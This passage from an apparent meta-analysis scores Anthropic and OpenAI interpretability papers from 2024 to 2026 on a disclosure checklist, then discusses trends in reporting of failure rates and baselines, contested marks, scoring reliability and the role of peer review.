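| Claude 3 Sonnet features, 2024 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 autoencoder, 2024 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit tracing, March 2025 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Introspection, October 2025 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Emotion concepts, April 2026 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural language autoencoders, May 2026 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
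| Workspace, July 2026 | 12 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

All seven full marks went to work published since October 2025. Six were for failure rates, steering denominators and simpler baselines, so the main change is that Anthropic now more often counts its trials and compares its methods with simpler ones. OpenAI has only one entry, from 2024, so the table can't show whether its reporting has changed.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the methods themselves. A swap takes one run on a question with a known answer, so a team can easily do 192 of them, whereas a single attribution graph can take an hour or two to read.

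No item is usually met in full. Papers at least partly disclose their selection rules, null results and assumptions wherever these items apply. Developers most often leave out entirely the number of candidates they examined, and none of the four works with a dictionary or a lens gives the share of its latents or readouts that people can understand. Disclosure of withheld material may have declined. The Sonnet paper gave reasons and examples, but the workspace paper has no statement about withheld material.

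Several marks are open to challenge. OpenAI could argue that it deserves full credit for downstream loss because it reported two measures and led with the less flattering one. Anthropic could point out that the list allows "not measured" as an answer, so its candour about unreadable readouts should count as compliance. Both companies could object to the requirement for a second variance figure, since Delisle and Tan documented the problem only in 2026. Dropping that requirement and accepting OpenAI's argument would give the three earliest works three full marks out of 33 and the four later ones nine out of 38, which would weaken the trend but not remove it.

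More than two-thirds of the marks are "partly", a broad category, and nobody has scored the works a second time. Lin and Liu's two coders often disagreed on a similar task, so a difference of one or two marks between papers means little.

Peer review made no visible difference, though one case can't settle the question. Reviewers for ICLR 2025 assessed OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, and Anthropic published the other six works itself.

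OpenAI had already announced the compute-equivalent figure in June 2024, so the reviewers weren't responsible for it. The phrase "a large fraction" still had no number attached after review.

Anthropic sought informal review for the workspace paper, whose acknowledgments thank 23 outside readers. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their queries. They italicized the passages on findings that came after their first draft, so readers can see which results arrived during the review.
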